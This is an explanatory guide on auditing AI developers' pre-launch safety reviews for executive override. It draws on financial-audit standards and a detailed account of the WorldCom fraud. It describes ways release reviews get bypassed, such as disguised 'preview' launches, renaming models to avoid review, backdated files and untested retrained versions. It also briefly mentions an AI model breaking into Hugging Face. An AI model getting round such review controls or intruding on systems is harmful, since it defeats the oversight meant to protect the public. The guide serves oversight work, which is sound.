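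Close calls may also depend on each other. If five of the eight concerned versions of the same model, and the reviewers relied on the same argument each time, the auditor has something closer to four separate decisions. If each of the four were a coin toss, all would go towards launch one time in 16. A badly compiled list can also create the whole pattern, since a list drawn from the files of launched models will contain only decisions that went towards launch. An auditor who checks many teams should expect some odd results. Among 30 teams with eight coin-toss decisions each, there is about an 11% chance that at least one team will have resolved all eight towards launch.

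The next step is to read the reasons for each decision. Suppose reviewers dismissed a worrying automated score in March because a study with human experts was reassuring, then dismissed a worrying expert study in July because the automated score was reassuring. Either decision might be sound, but together they suggest that someone chose the method to suit the result. This pattern resembles one of the IAASB's signs of bias, a change in method without new circumstances, and is better evidence of bias than a count of decisions.

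A mixed record does not clear the developer either. Three of the eight decisions might have favoured caution, all on minor products, while the other five, all on important products, favoured launch.

The auditor should also judge each decision by what the reviewers knew at the time. The PCAOB similarly cautions that its own look-back is not intended to challenge the judgements auditors made a year earlier with the information they then had.

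### Asking why an odd launch took the form it did

Auditors also examine large transactions that fall outside a company's normal business or look strange in their timing, size or nature. The PCAOB requires them to find out the business purpose of each one. They compare the documents with the managers' explanation and check whether the company approved the transaction under its own policies. Warning signs include a needlessly complex structure, or a deal that the company makes just before the end of the reporting period and undoes soon afterwards. Auditors consider whether the transaction helps the company reach a financial target and whether managers care more about how to account for it than about its substance. The IAASB also treats it as a warning sign when managers have not discussed the transaction with the board and have documented it poorly.

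Auditors can use the same approach on launches that do not follow the usual process. They record the developer's stated reason, work out what staff would have done if it were the real one, and check whether staff did it.

Developers often give early access to a small group, and this can be a safety measure. Suppose Heron's developer opened "Heron Preview" on 20 May, saying it wanted feedback from selected testers, and the panel finished its review on 30 May. If that was the real reason, the auditor would expect to find a list of testers, a limit on their number and someone who read the feedback. If instead anyone could sign up, 60,000 people used the model before 1 June and nobody opened the feedback folder, the real launch was on 20 May, ten days before the review finished.

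When a model reaches users through a partner, as in Microsoft's GPT-4 trial in India, each company may assume that the other has arranged the review. An auditor should read the contract to see who had to request the review. The auditor should also ask the partner directly when its first customer gained access, because that answer does not come from the developer's managers.

Auditors need to check whether a renamed version's name matches how much the model changed. If the team presents "Heron 1.1" as a minor update, the auditor can look at how much further training it received and compare its scores with Heron's. The messages in which staff chose the name may be more useful evidence. If staff discussed whether "1.1" would keep the model out of review but said little about what the model could do, they were behaving like managers who care more about a deal's accounting treatment than its substance.

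As with an overrule, the auditor should also ask whether the board's safety committee knew of the unusual form before the launch.

### Making some tests unpredictable

A company's staff learn what its auditors usually ask for, so anyone who wants to hide something can prepare those records well. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to vary what they test, when and how much. They might arrive unannounced, change how they choose samples, or test items they previously skipped as too small. The PCAOB's examples include surprise counts of cash or inventory.

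At an AI developer, the auditor could ask mid-quarter for the complete file on a minor launch from eight months earlier. The auditor might examine models for staff use one year and the raw output of a biology test, rather than its summary, the next. The auditor could also send a harmless dummy model through the release tool without an approval code to see whether the tool stops it. The auditor would have to arrange this with someone outside the release team, such as the chair of the board's safety committee, so that the trial did not cause a real incident.

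Surprise audits can be disruptive, because the few specialists the auditor needs may be busy testing the next model. Gomez and colleagues list quarterly reviews, ad hoc reviews and continuous auditing as alternatives to an annual cycle, and warn that more frequent audits create friction for development and safety teams. But a company that knows the auditor will come every January and ask for the same launch files has eleven months to tidy them.

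### What does not carry over

Major AI releases are so few that software for finding outliers among journal entries is of little use on them. A large company may record many thousands of journal entries, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or three or four a year. At that rate it could also take years to collect eight close calls, and by then the developer may have replaced both the reviewers and the framework. But the auditor can examine every major launch instead of sampling, and can enlarge the set by including minor updates, releases to staff and changes to safeguards.

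Safety reviews have nothing like a double-entry ledger. In bookkeeping, every entry changes at least two accounts by matching amounts, so a false entry also affects another account. If a manager invents a sale, the accounts will show a customer who owes money and never pays it. A required approval that nobody requested leaves no such trace, so the auditor has to run a completeness test, which compares the approvals with a separate record. Managers can still get around the ledger by adjusting the financial statements outside it, but it gives financial auditors a check that auditors of AI releases lack.

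The most serious difference is that later events seldom show whether a safety judgement was right. Auditors can eventually compare an estimate of bad debts with what customers paid, or a building's valuation with its market price. If reviewers decide that Heron cannot help a novice make a biological weapon and nothing happens, they may have been right, or the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. If they wrongly delay a model, there is no evidence of the mistake. Step four of the look-back will therefore often find nothing.

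Sometimes a later event shows whether a review reached the right conclusion, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. More often the auditor will depend on substitutes, such as retesting an old model with newer methods or asking outside testers to repeat an evaluation. Newer methods usually draw more ability out of a model, so a higher score today does not show that the reviewers were careless. The fair comparison is with the methods available when they decided.

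Financial auditors also have a clearer target than auditors of AI safety reviews. They look for false or missing information in the accounts that is large enough to matter to readers, and they can usually measure it in money. An executive who overrides a safety review may publish nothing false. The most dangerous launch may also bring in little revenue, so an auditor of AI releases cannot use sales to decide which launches to examine most closely.

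Even in accounting, any of these procedures can miss an override. The PCAOB acknowledges that a properly planned audit can miss a fraud, particularly if several people agree on the same false story, and that auditors are not trained to detect forged documents.

### A proposal for AI developers

Such tests might fit within the governance audits proposed by Gomez and colleagues, who divide internal audits at AI developers into three levels. Model audits cover dangerous capabilities and refusals, system audits cover matters such as access and logging, and governance audits cover decision rights, release gates and override controls. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits low on cost and on friction with launches. They also expect the results to stay valid longer than those of model audits, because a company changes its committees less often than attackers find new ways past a model's safeguards.

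The low cost is plausible for an audit of who may decide what. An audit of whether somebody overrode the review would probably cost more, because it needs the logs, saved models and test results that belong to the other two levels. Gomez and colleagues also describe a combined audit of all three levels, which they rate as the most expensive and the most resilient. An auditor testing for override would need something close to that, at least for the few riskiest launches.

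## How did WorldCom's internal auditors uncover an override by senior executives?

In June 2002 the internal auditors of WorldCom, then the second-largest long-distance telephone company in the United States, found that its finance chief had hidden billions of dollars of costs. They read journal entries and asked for the supporting documents, much as the auditing standards on management override now require.

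WorldCom's board set up a special committee of three new directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) gives the fullest account of the case. According to MCI (2003), as WorldCom by then called itself, a former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, helped lead the work as the committee's lawyer. The committee could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers, who ran the accounts, but it had their emails, the ledger and interviews with many of their colleagues.

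### How moving a cost raised the reported profit

*Line costs* are what a telephone company pays to carry a call from one end to the other. When a WorldCom customer in Chicago called Paris, WorldCom might have to pay a local company in Chicago and a French one for their parts of the route. Line costs made up about half of WorldCom's expenses.

Under accounting rules, a company subtracts such a payment from its revenue in the quarter when it uses the line. If the company buys a cable instead, the cable will last for years, so the company records it as an asset and charges the cost to profit gradually, as depreciation. Accountants call this *capitalising* the cost.

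Suppose a telephone company takes in $100 million in a quarter. It pays $50 million in line costs and $52 million for everything else, so it loses $2 million. Its accountants then move $8 million of the line costs out of expenses and record them as equipment. Expenses fall to $94 million, and the company reports a profit of $6 million, though it has paid out the same amount of cash. If the accountants spread the $8 million over ten years, it reduces profit by only $200,000 a quarter.

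The company will also find it hard to stop. If business stays the same and the accountants move nothing in the next quarter, the reported result falls from a profit of $6 million to a loss of $2.2 million, and investors will ask what went wrong.

WorldCom capitalised about $3.5 billion of line costs between the first quarter of 2001 and the first quarter of 2002. In the second quarter of 2001, it capitalised $560 million and reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million. The entries also kept reported line costs at about 42% of revenue, a figure that investors watched, when the true share was typically above 50%. In 1999 and 2000 the company had reduced its reported line costs by improperly using about $3.3 billion, mostly money set aside for future bills, but little of the money set aside was left by the end of 2000.

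Myers knew the objection to capitalising line costs. In July 2000 an accounting manager suggested treating the cost of unused network capacity as an asset. Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, replied that he and Myers could "find no support within the current accounting guidelines" for it. WorldCom first recorded line costs as assets nine months later.

### What the auditors missed in 2001

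Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which reported in most respects to Sullivan. The department examined operations, such as spending in the field, and left auditing the accounts to the company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. When the department began a review of line costs in July 2001, Myers told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security not to let the auditors see the adjustments made at headquarters, and the employee complied.

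Later that year the department audited capital spending. In December it received a chart showing that "Corporate" had spent $2.3 billion in the first three quarters, about a third of the company's total. The group that ran the telephone network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, asked what kinds of projects made up the corporate figure. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he received, but the chart soon changed. The auditors' final report listed corporate spending as $174 million, with a footnote that this excluded several items, including "line costs".

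So the auditors' own report contained a clue to the fraud, because it wrongly listed operating expenses in a table of capital spending. The table was only background to an audit of other matters, and nobody followed it up. One employee told the committee that the department also did not want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

### How the auditors found the entries

Ebbers resigned in April 2002. At the end of May, Cooper's department brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending and widened it to include some of the accounting. Witnesses disagreed about the reason. Some pointed to an article about a former employee's complaints over WorldCom's accounting for labour costs, but Cooper said its allegations had not prompted the audit. She had also clashed with Sullivan that spring over unpaid bills in the wireless business. She said he screamed at her that she might know how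 to run an audit but not a business.

On 29 May the auditors asked Sanjeev Sethi, who reported on capital spending, why different internal reports gave different totals. He said that part of the gap came from "prepaid capacity", which had been running at about $800 million a quarter, and that he did not understand it. Mark Abide, who kept the company's property records, told them the same day that he had recorded such amounts but was not sure what they were. Both men knew much more than they said, and they referred the auditors to Myers.

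Myers tried to put the auditors off. On 4 June he asked Cooper by email "what is there to do in Capex [capital spending] since we are spending nothing". About a week later she mentioned the follow-up audit to Sullivan, who told her openly that prepaid capacity meant capitalised line costs. He asked her to delay the audit until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter, because management had things to "clean up" in a planned restructuring.

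The delay would have helped him. His comments had suggested that he planned to reduce the inflated assets by including them in a large restructuring charge later in 2002. Auditors who arrived after that charge and examined only the second quarter would have missed all five quarters in which the company had capitalised line costs. Cooper's team ignored the request.

Gene Morse, another of her managers, gained access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found one for the first quarter of 2002. He said the entries were easy to find because the amounts were so large and round. The table shows how the accountants recorded the amounts for the five quarters.

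| Quarter | Amount capitalised | How the accountants recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | Several entries in April, after they had "parked" some of the money in another account |
| Second, 2001 | $560 million | One round entry on 17 July |
| Third, 2001 | $743 million | An entry of $742,725,000 on 19 October, after Myers had passed on the rough figure on a Post-it note |
| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | $941 million to furniture and fixtures on 23 January, and a $100 million correction two days later |
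| First, 2002 | $818 million | Entries of $718 million and $100 million in April |

The accountants made all of these entries after the quarter ended. A search for round sums would have missed some of them. The missing paperwork was a more reliable sign, because WorldCom normally approved capital spending through a form called an Authorization for Expenditure, and none of the prepaid capacity had one.

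On 17 June Cooper and Smith asked in person for documents supporting the entries. Betty Vinson, an accountant who had recorded several of them, said she did not know what prepaid capacity was for and that Yates or Myers would have the documents. Yates said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. That spring, after receiving a spending report that left out the latest $818 million, Yates had written to Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" Myers then told Cooper and Smith that he had no support for the entries and was not going to create any.

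### From the audit committee to the public

Cooper had already gone over Sullivan's head to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* dates her report to him to about 12 June. She also told Farrell Malone, the partner in charge at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as outside auditor. Both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before taking the matter to the full committee.

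The company told the public eight days after Myers made his admission. On 18 June he told Malone that the accounting was wrong but had been difficult to stop. The next day Sullivan asked Myers, in front of Malone, to look for other expenses that the company should have capitalised, presumably to offset the error. Myers later indicated that he would have to create documents for this, and Malone replied that he did not want to see fabricated support. On the morning of 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off informing the committee for the rest of the week. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day.

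Sullivan argued that WorldCom had leased capacity because it expected customers to come, so it should record the cost when their payments arrived. Some directors without accounting training found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry. The committee gave him until Monday, 24 June, to put his case in writing.

Sullivan produced two pages with no calculation of the amounts. In April 2001 managers had listed about $971 million of costs that the company might defer that year, and many of the employees involved thought even that figure aggressive. WorldCom capitalised $2.7 billion in 2001. Beresford and colleagues also noticed that the only consistent effect of the amounts was to keep line costs at 42% of revenue. Even if Sullivan believed in his theory, he had not told Andersen about the change or disclosed it to investors, as an executive openly departing from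 a policy would have done.

KPMG rejected the argument on 24 June, and Andersen withdrew its approval of the 2001 accounts. WorldCom fired Sullivan, and Myers resigned. On 25 June the company announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs into assets. By August it had identified $7.182 billion of improper accounting. Beresford and colleagues later found $9.25 billion, most of it in line costs, and later estimates reached $11 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

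Sullivan told Bobbitt that Ebbers had known about the capitalised costs. Ebbers blamed his subordinates, but in 2005 a court convicted him of fraud and conspiracy and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### Why the outside auditor missed it

Andersen identified the main risks and checked whether WorldCom had controls against them, but did little testing of the entries themselves. This works badly when the people who run the controls are committing the fraud. Andersen privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, yet rated the risk of fraud no higher than moderate. In June 2001 its staff met to consider how WorldCom's managers might cheat. They named improper capitalisation as a significant risk, judged it unlikely, and did not change their audit plan.

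They tested capital spending by picking a few approved projects and looking for an invoice or similar document for each, so they could not find spending that had no project behind it. A completeness test that started from the ledger could have exposed it.

Andersen also asked repeatedly for access to the computerised ledger, but Myers refused, and Andersen seems never to have told the audit committee. Andersen appears to have found the steady 42% reassuring, though it might have raised suspicion in an industry whose costs were climbing.

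WorldCom's staff also hid information from Andersen. In August 2001 they learned that Andersen planned to test the account that held the capitalised line costs. Abide then moved the first quarter's $544 million out of that account and recorded it as ten fiber-optic assets of $54.4 million each. Colleagues labelled these assets "SS Capacity", after Scott Sullivan. Staff later prepared altered revenue reports for Andersen.

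Andersen said that its work had met professional standards and that important information about line costs had been withheld, according to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Fraud may be Largest in History*. Its lead partner told Congress that the company had never handed over its list of adjustments made at headquarters. The committee's findings partly support this defence, since it found no evidence that Andersen knew about the capitalised costs. But an auditor can tell the board when a client refuses to show it the main accounting record, and Andersen apparently did not. The committee qualified its conclusion because it saw only some of Andersen's papers and Andersen's staff would not talk to it.

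### Why the staff who knew stayed silent

A few employees refused to help. Brian Higgins, who worked for Sethi, refused to allocate the fourth quarter's amount among the company's businesses, so Sethi did it himself. In April 2002 Abide refused to record the latest entry and said nobody in his group would do it either. Vinson recorded it two weeks later. Refusing protected these employees, but the entries still went through because someone else was willing to do the work.

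Many staff were afraid for their jobs, especially in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers. Sethi feared that losing his job would put his immigration status at risk. When one employee asked Yates about a discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw him out of the window if he showed the numbers to the auditors. Others trusted Sullivan, who had won an award from *CFO Magazine*, and assumed he had found a legitimate loophole.

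According to a teaching case from Auburn University, Vinson and her colleague Troy Normand planned to resign until Sullivan persuaded them that the company needed them and that he would take full responsibility. Vinson kept making entries while she looked for another job, according to the University of New Mexico's case.

Staff also had no obvious place to take their concerns. They knew that Cooper's internal audit department reported to Sullivan, and one said that going to it would have put his job in danger. As far as the committee could tell, nobody had raised an accounting concern with the department before April 2002.

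### What made detection possible

Access to the data mattered most. In 2002 the auditors read the ledger entries themselves, whereas in 2001 they had worked from a chart that other departments prepared and then revised. In May 2002 Robert Pierson, an operations manager, independently found the same entries within about ten minutes of searching the ledger. An internal auditor at an AI developer would similarly need to search the server logs and release records without asking the release team to extract them.

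Cooper could also take her concerns to someone above Sullivan. Her link to the board was weak, since the audit committee met for only three to five hours a year and had little say in what the auditors examined. But Bobbitt supported her against Sullivan and refused to delay. Without him, she might have lost her job and achieved nothing.

The auditors were also lucky in their timing. By June 2002 Ebbers had left, KPMG had no past audits of WorldCom to defend, and operations managers were asking Sullivan awkward questions about the same figures. The fraud had already lasted about three years, so the case is weak evidence that an internal audit department will catch an override quickly.

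The missing document settled the matter because directors could not dispute the controller's statement that there was no support for $818 million, even if they could argue about whether unused capacity was an asset.

This worked partly because Myers refused to invent the evidence. A less scrupulous controller might have given Cooper calculations made that week, and she would then have had to show when they were written.

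## How can dates show that a review was skipped, shortened or written up afterwards?

Auditors of AI launches, unlike Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom, may receive a complete file in which every form has a plausible date. They must then check whether the dates are true.

They can do this by *reconciliation*, which means comparing two records of the same events, kept by different people, and explaining every difference. For AI launches, a reconciliation could have six steps:

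1. List every launch in the period from a source outside the review team, as in a completeness test.
2. Find the date of each main event in the review file and in a second source that the reviewers cannot edit.
3. Check that the events happened in the right order.
4. Check that the intervals between them were long enough.
5. Check that users received the version that the testers had tested.
6. Follow up each launch that fails a check, and look for an approved exception.

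### Collecting the dates

Eight events are enough for most launches.

| Event | Independent source for its date | Order it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| The team freezes the model version | Storage log for the saved copy | Before the final tests begin |
| Tests begin | Log of computing jobs, outside laboratory's records | After the freeze |
| Tests end | The last test run in the same records | Before the recommendation |
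| The panel makes its recommendation | Members' calendars and messages | Before the approval |
| The executive approves | Server log of the approval system | Before first outside access |
| The first outside user gets access | Deployment log, billing data, customer's own records | After the approval |
| The company announces the launch | Archived copy of its website, press reports | No fixed place |
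| The company publishes the system card | Log of the publishing system, archived web page | No later than first outside access |

Some of these sources are easier to change than others. A person can type any date on a form, and the date on a file may show only when someone last copied it. An organiser can edit a calendar entry, although the original invitation usually survives in other people's mailboxes. The best internal evidence is a log that a machine writes at the time on a system the release team does not run. Since a senior executive might be able to have even that log altered, the auditor should get at least one date for each of the riskiest launches from a source outside the company, such as a laboratory's invoice.

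An auditor could use anti-theft records to find out when a copy of Heron reached the servers that customers use. OpenAI lists detailed logging among its protections for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks its signatories to keep a secure registry of every device and location that stores such weights.

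If the developer deletes its deployment logs after 90 days, an auditor who comes once a year will find no logs for most of that year's launches. Signatories of the EU code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but the code's list of required records does not include server logs. The auditor should therefore copy the relevant log entries every quarter or ask the developer to keep them longer.

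### Checking the order

Each break in the order points to a different problem. If the tests ended after the panel's recommendation, the panel advised without the full results. If the recommendation came after the approval, the executive decided without the panel's advice, which some frameworks allow. If the approval came after the first outside access, it was given after the fact. If there was no recommendation or approval, the developer may have skipped the review. A missing date should therefore count as a failed check, even when someone offers to fill it in.

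The announcement has no fixed place because companies often name a launch date before the review is over, which breaks no rule.

The auditor needs times as well as dates, because if the approval and the first outside access are both dated 1 June, the dates alone don't show which came first. If a developer reviews a model separately for staff use and for customers, as OpenAI does, the auditor runs the check once for each review.

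Documents dated in the right order may still have been written afterwards, so the auditor should also check them for anything their author could not have known or used on the stated date. A report written on 28 May could not describe a test run that began on 3 June, answer a customer complaint from 5 June or use a form that the company introduced in July. Finding no such slips proves little, because a careful person can avoid them.

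### Checking the intervals

Even when the dates are in order, they may show that the review was too short to be useful. The auditor can compare the review's length with three things.

One benchmark for the length of a review is any minimum in the developer's own rules. Where the rules contain none, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the EU code provides a reference point. The European Commission gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and test methods, including time to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. This is an example of adequate time, so a 12-day review is not automatically a breach, but it is a good reason to ask the testers what they left out.

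The auditor can also compare a review's length with the developer's earlier reviews. If the last ten updates had reviews of between 8 and 14 working days, a review of three days needs an explanation. The auditor should compare each launch with a fixed earlier period as well as with recent launches, because reviews can shrink gradually. If a developer starts with 20 working days and cuts each review by 10%, the eighth review will take fewer than ten days, though none was much shorter than the one before it. Better automation may be the reason, which the auditor can check by counting the tests in each review, since automation should make the work faster without removing any of it.

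Even a review that lasted 30 calendar days may have included only three days of testing, with the file waiting in somebody's inbox for the rest. The log of computing jobs will show which days the tests ran.

The auditor should also compare the length of the review with the size of the change. Three days may be generous for an update that corrects how the model writes dates, but far too short for one that lets it run code on a customer's computer. The EU code's examples of changes that can matter include further training after the main run, access to additional tools, and more computing power for each answer. An auditor could score every launch on these and look for large changes with short reviews.

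A short review is sometimes correct even for a new model. Under the EU code, signatories can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. They must have run lightweight tests on which the new model scored no higher than the earlier one, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. They must also expect no materially different ways for harm to occur, and know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. OpenAI similarly provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations of updated models. In these cases the auditor checks whether someone did the shorter review before the launch, because anyone can claim afterwards that a model was obviously safe.

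### Checking that users got the tested version

Dates can also show that the panel reviewed the wrong model. If the testers finished on 20 May and engineers saved the released copy on 26 May, the released copy may differ from the one tested. The auditor can check whether the two files are identical by comparing their *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a whole file, and changing a single number in the model will, for practical purposes, always change the hash. The comparison works only if the testers recorded the hash of the copy they tested, so the developer should have its test software record it on every run.

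Two hashes can differ for harmless reasons. Engineers may have converted the model to another file format or compressed it to make it cheaper to run. The variant that almost never refuses a request will also have a different hash from the one customers get. In these cases the auditor needs the storage records that show which saved copy each version came from, and a dated note from whoever assessed the difference.

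Matching hashes do not prove that the panel reviewed the version users received either, because the weights are only part of that version. The EU code treats the same model with different tools or safeguards as a different version. Heron with a web browser attached may be more dangerous than the version the panel reviewed, even though the weights are identical. The auditor should also compare the tools, the filters and the standing instructions the developer gives the model before each conversation.

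### An example with 40 launches

Suppose a larger developer had 40 launches in a year: four new models, 21 updates, nine releases to staff and six changes to safeguards. Its rules require a review of at least ten working days for a new model and five for an update, and a written comparison if anyone trains a model further after the tests. The auditor collects dates for eight events per launch, up to 320 in all, and a simple program can take most of them from the logs. The checks flag six launches.

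| Launch | What the dates show | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|---|
| 4, new model | Tests began six days before the team froze the version | The testers repeated every test on the frozen version |
| 11, update | The approval came six hours after first outside access | The two logs used different time zones |
| 17, new model | Outsiders had access nine days before the approval | Only contracted testers had access |
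| 23, update | The test report entered the archive four days after the launch | The panel had received the same report before the launch |
| 29, update | The review took two working days | The tests were incomplete, with no approved exception |
| 36, update | Engineers saved the released copy six days after the tests ended | They had trained the model further, with no approved exception |

Starting tests on an early version of the launch 4 model was sensible because it gave the testers more time. It would have been a problem only if the early results had been used in place of results on the final model. The job log shows that the testers reran everything after the freeze. If they had repeated only the automated tests, the auditor would ask who decided that the earlier study with human experts still applied, and when.

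For launch 11, the approval system recorded the approval at 1.40 a.m. on 15 March, while the deployment log recorded the first outside user at 7.30 p.m. on 14 March. But the approval system used Coordinated Universal Time and the deployment log used Californian time, which was seven hours behind. The approval therefore came at 6.40 p.m. in California, 50 minutes before the first user. An auditor can avoid false flags like this by checking with the engineers which time zone each system uses, then converting every time to one zone before comparing them.

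Launch 17 had staged access, in which a developer admits small groups before everyone else. The auditor asked for the list of accounts and found 12 people on it, all at two outside laboratories and under contract to test the model. If the list had included customers using the model for their own work, the approval would have come too late.

The report on launch 23 looked as though someone had written it after the launch because an assistant had filed it late. The email server showed that its author had sent it to the panel two days before the launch, and the attachment had the same hash as the archived file. If the hashes had differed, the auditor would have compared the two texts to see whether someone had corrected the spelling or changed the conclusion.

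The evidence also counted against an innocent explanation for Launch 29, such as the reviewers starting work before they opened the form or the update being trivial. The logs contained no earlier tests, half of the cybersecurity tests had never run, and the update let the model run code by itself. The head of product said that the panel's chair had agreed by phone to a shorter review. The chair remembered the call, but the company's rules did not allow the chair to approve exceptions, and the exception register had no entry for the launch.

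On launch 36, the auditor first checked whether the engineers had only compressed the model. They had given it another round of training to make its answers shorter, and nobody had compared the new version with the one the panel had approved. The change may well have been harmless. A later test confirming this would make the breach less serious, but it could not replace the comparison that the rules required before launch.

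Launches 29 and 36 were therefore bypasses. In both, the approval came before the first outside access, so an auditor who checked only for timely approval would have passed them. The dates do not show whether a senior person knew about either fault, so they cannot support a finding of management override.

### Why a sample is not enough

Auditors often test a sample of items, because a company may have too many to test them all. Suppose the auditor had picked ten of the 40 launches at random. The chance that launch 29 is among the 30 left out is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 launches are also left out, so the chance that launch 36 is among them is 29/39. The chance of missing both is:

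30/40 × 29/39 = 870/1,560, or about 56%.

If two of 40 launches bypassed review and the auditor tests 10 at random, the auditor would more often than not find neither bypass and might report that the control had worked all year. The chance of finding both is only 10/40 × 9/39, or about 6%. To bring the chance of missing both below 5%, the auditor would have to test 31 of the 40 launches, and at that point it makes more sense to test them all.

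The auditor can check the dates of every launch because most of the work is in the follow-up, which in this example covers only six launches. Sampling still makes sense for slower tasks, such as reading the raw output of the biology tests on launches whose dates are in order. The auditor needs to read some of that output, because a panel can take four weeks over a review and still do it badly.

### Deadlines set by law

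Some of these dates are binding regardless of the developer's own rules. The main texts that set them are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the EU code, and New York's RAISE Act.

| Source of the rule | Document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Before the model's deployment or at the same time |
| SB 53 | Changed safety framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of a material change |
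| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use, for a state agency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| EU code | Safety framework | Approved at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market |
| EU code | Model Report | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later on certain conditions |
| EU code | Updated Model Report after a deliberate change | Complete before the changed model goes on the market |
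| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Transparency report | The same as in SB 53 |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results in the transparency report, which can be a system card that contains the required information. The law sets no minimum length for the tests, but a developer can't summarize results it doesn't yet have, so it must finish the assessments its framework requires before the report is due.

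The developer must state the model's release date in the report, so the auditor can compare this public date with the deployment log. A false date, or a false claim that the developer finished its required tests before launch, could also violate California law, which prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

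SB 53 also helps to date deployment when access is staged. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, but not when the third party's primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving access to the 12 contracted testers in launch 17 would therefore not have counted as deployment. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in 2026 not to release to the public, is a harder case. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic formed a group of technology and security companies to deal with the software flaws that the model could find. Companies using a model to look for software flaws are probably not evaluating it, so this limited access probably counts as deployment. Anthropic did publish a system card for the model.

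California lets a large developer decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, but the developer must explain in its framework how it decides. The auditor would apply the developer's test to each update and check the date of the decision.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a website about the law, explains that the EU code is voluntary and that a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

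Signatories must send their Model Report, which explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable, to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. They may send it up to 15 business days later only if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim version without delay, with their reasons for going ahead. If Heron launched in Europe on 1 June, its full report could arrive about three weeks later without breaking the code. Signatories must still complete the assessment itself before the model goes on the market, so an auditor who finds a report dated 15 June should check when the developer finished the assessment.

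Summaries of the law can mislead auditors about deadlines. CMS wrote that signatories must complete the full risk assessment two weeks before a European launch. Under the code itself, the two-week deadline applies to the developer's framework, and the assessment only has to be complete before the launch. An auditor who relied on the summary would wrongly flag a developer that finished its assessment of Heron on 30 May.

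A developer that sells in both the EU and California has to meet the stricter deadline for each document. OpenAI uses the same document as its EU Model Report and its Californian transparency report. If it used the EU's extra 15 business days, it would still need to publish the Californian summaries, in a system card or another document, by launch day. OpenAI also plans to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The corresponding exception in the EU code omits "materially" and also requires that the model's tendencies and its access to tools and other resources have not changed. For a European launch, the auditor should use the code's wording.

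The RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The bill that rewrote the act (New York State Senate, 2026) matches California's deadline for transparency reports and its definition of deployment. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the same deadline. Under the bill, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document or to follow the developer's own framework.

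Under the bill, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or other important details change. The renewal date is unrelated to any particular model's review. An auditor should leave New York's deadlines out of checks on 2026 launches and add them for launches from 1 January 2027.

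## What do public records show about shortened testing and late documents at AI developers?

People outside an AI developer usually know only when customers could first use a model, when the company published the system card, and what staff have told reporters. An internal auditor can also compare the company's review files with its server logs. The public records show several short reviews and late documents since 2024, but they seldom show whether anyone broke a rule.

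### Reports of hurried tests at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet that date, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

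Both sides therefore agree that the tests were quick but disagree about whether they were good enough. The party suggests that, before they had any results, managers already expected to keep the launch date, so a tester with bad news would have had to ask for an awkward change of plan. It doesn't prove that the date was fixed, because a company can book a party and still postpone a launch.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company's staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

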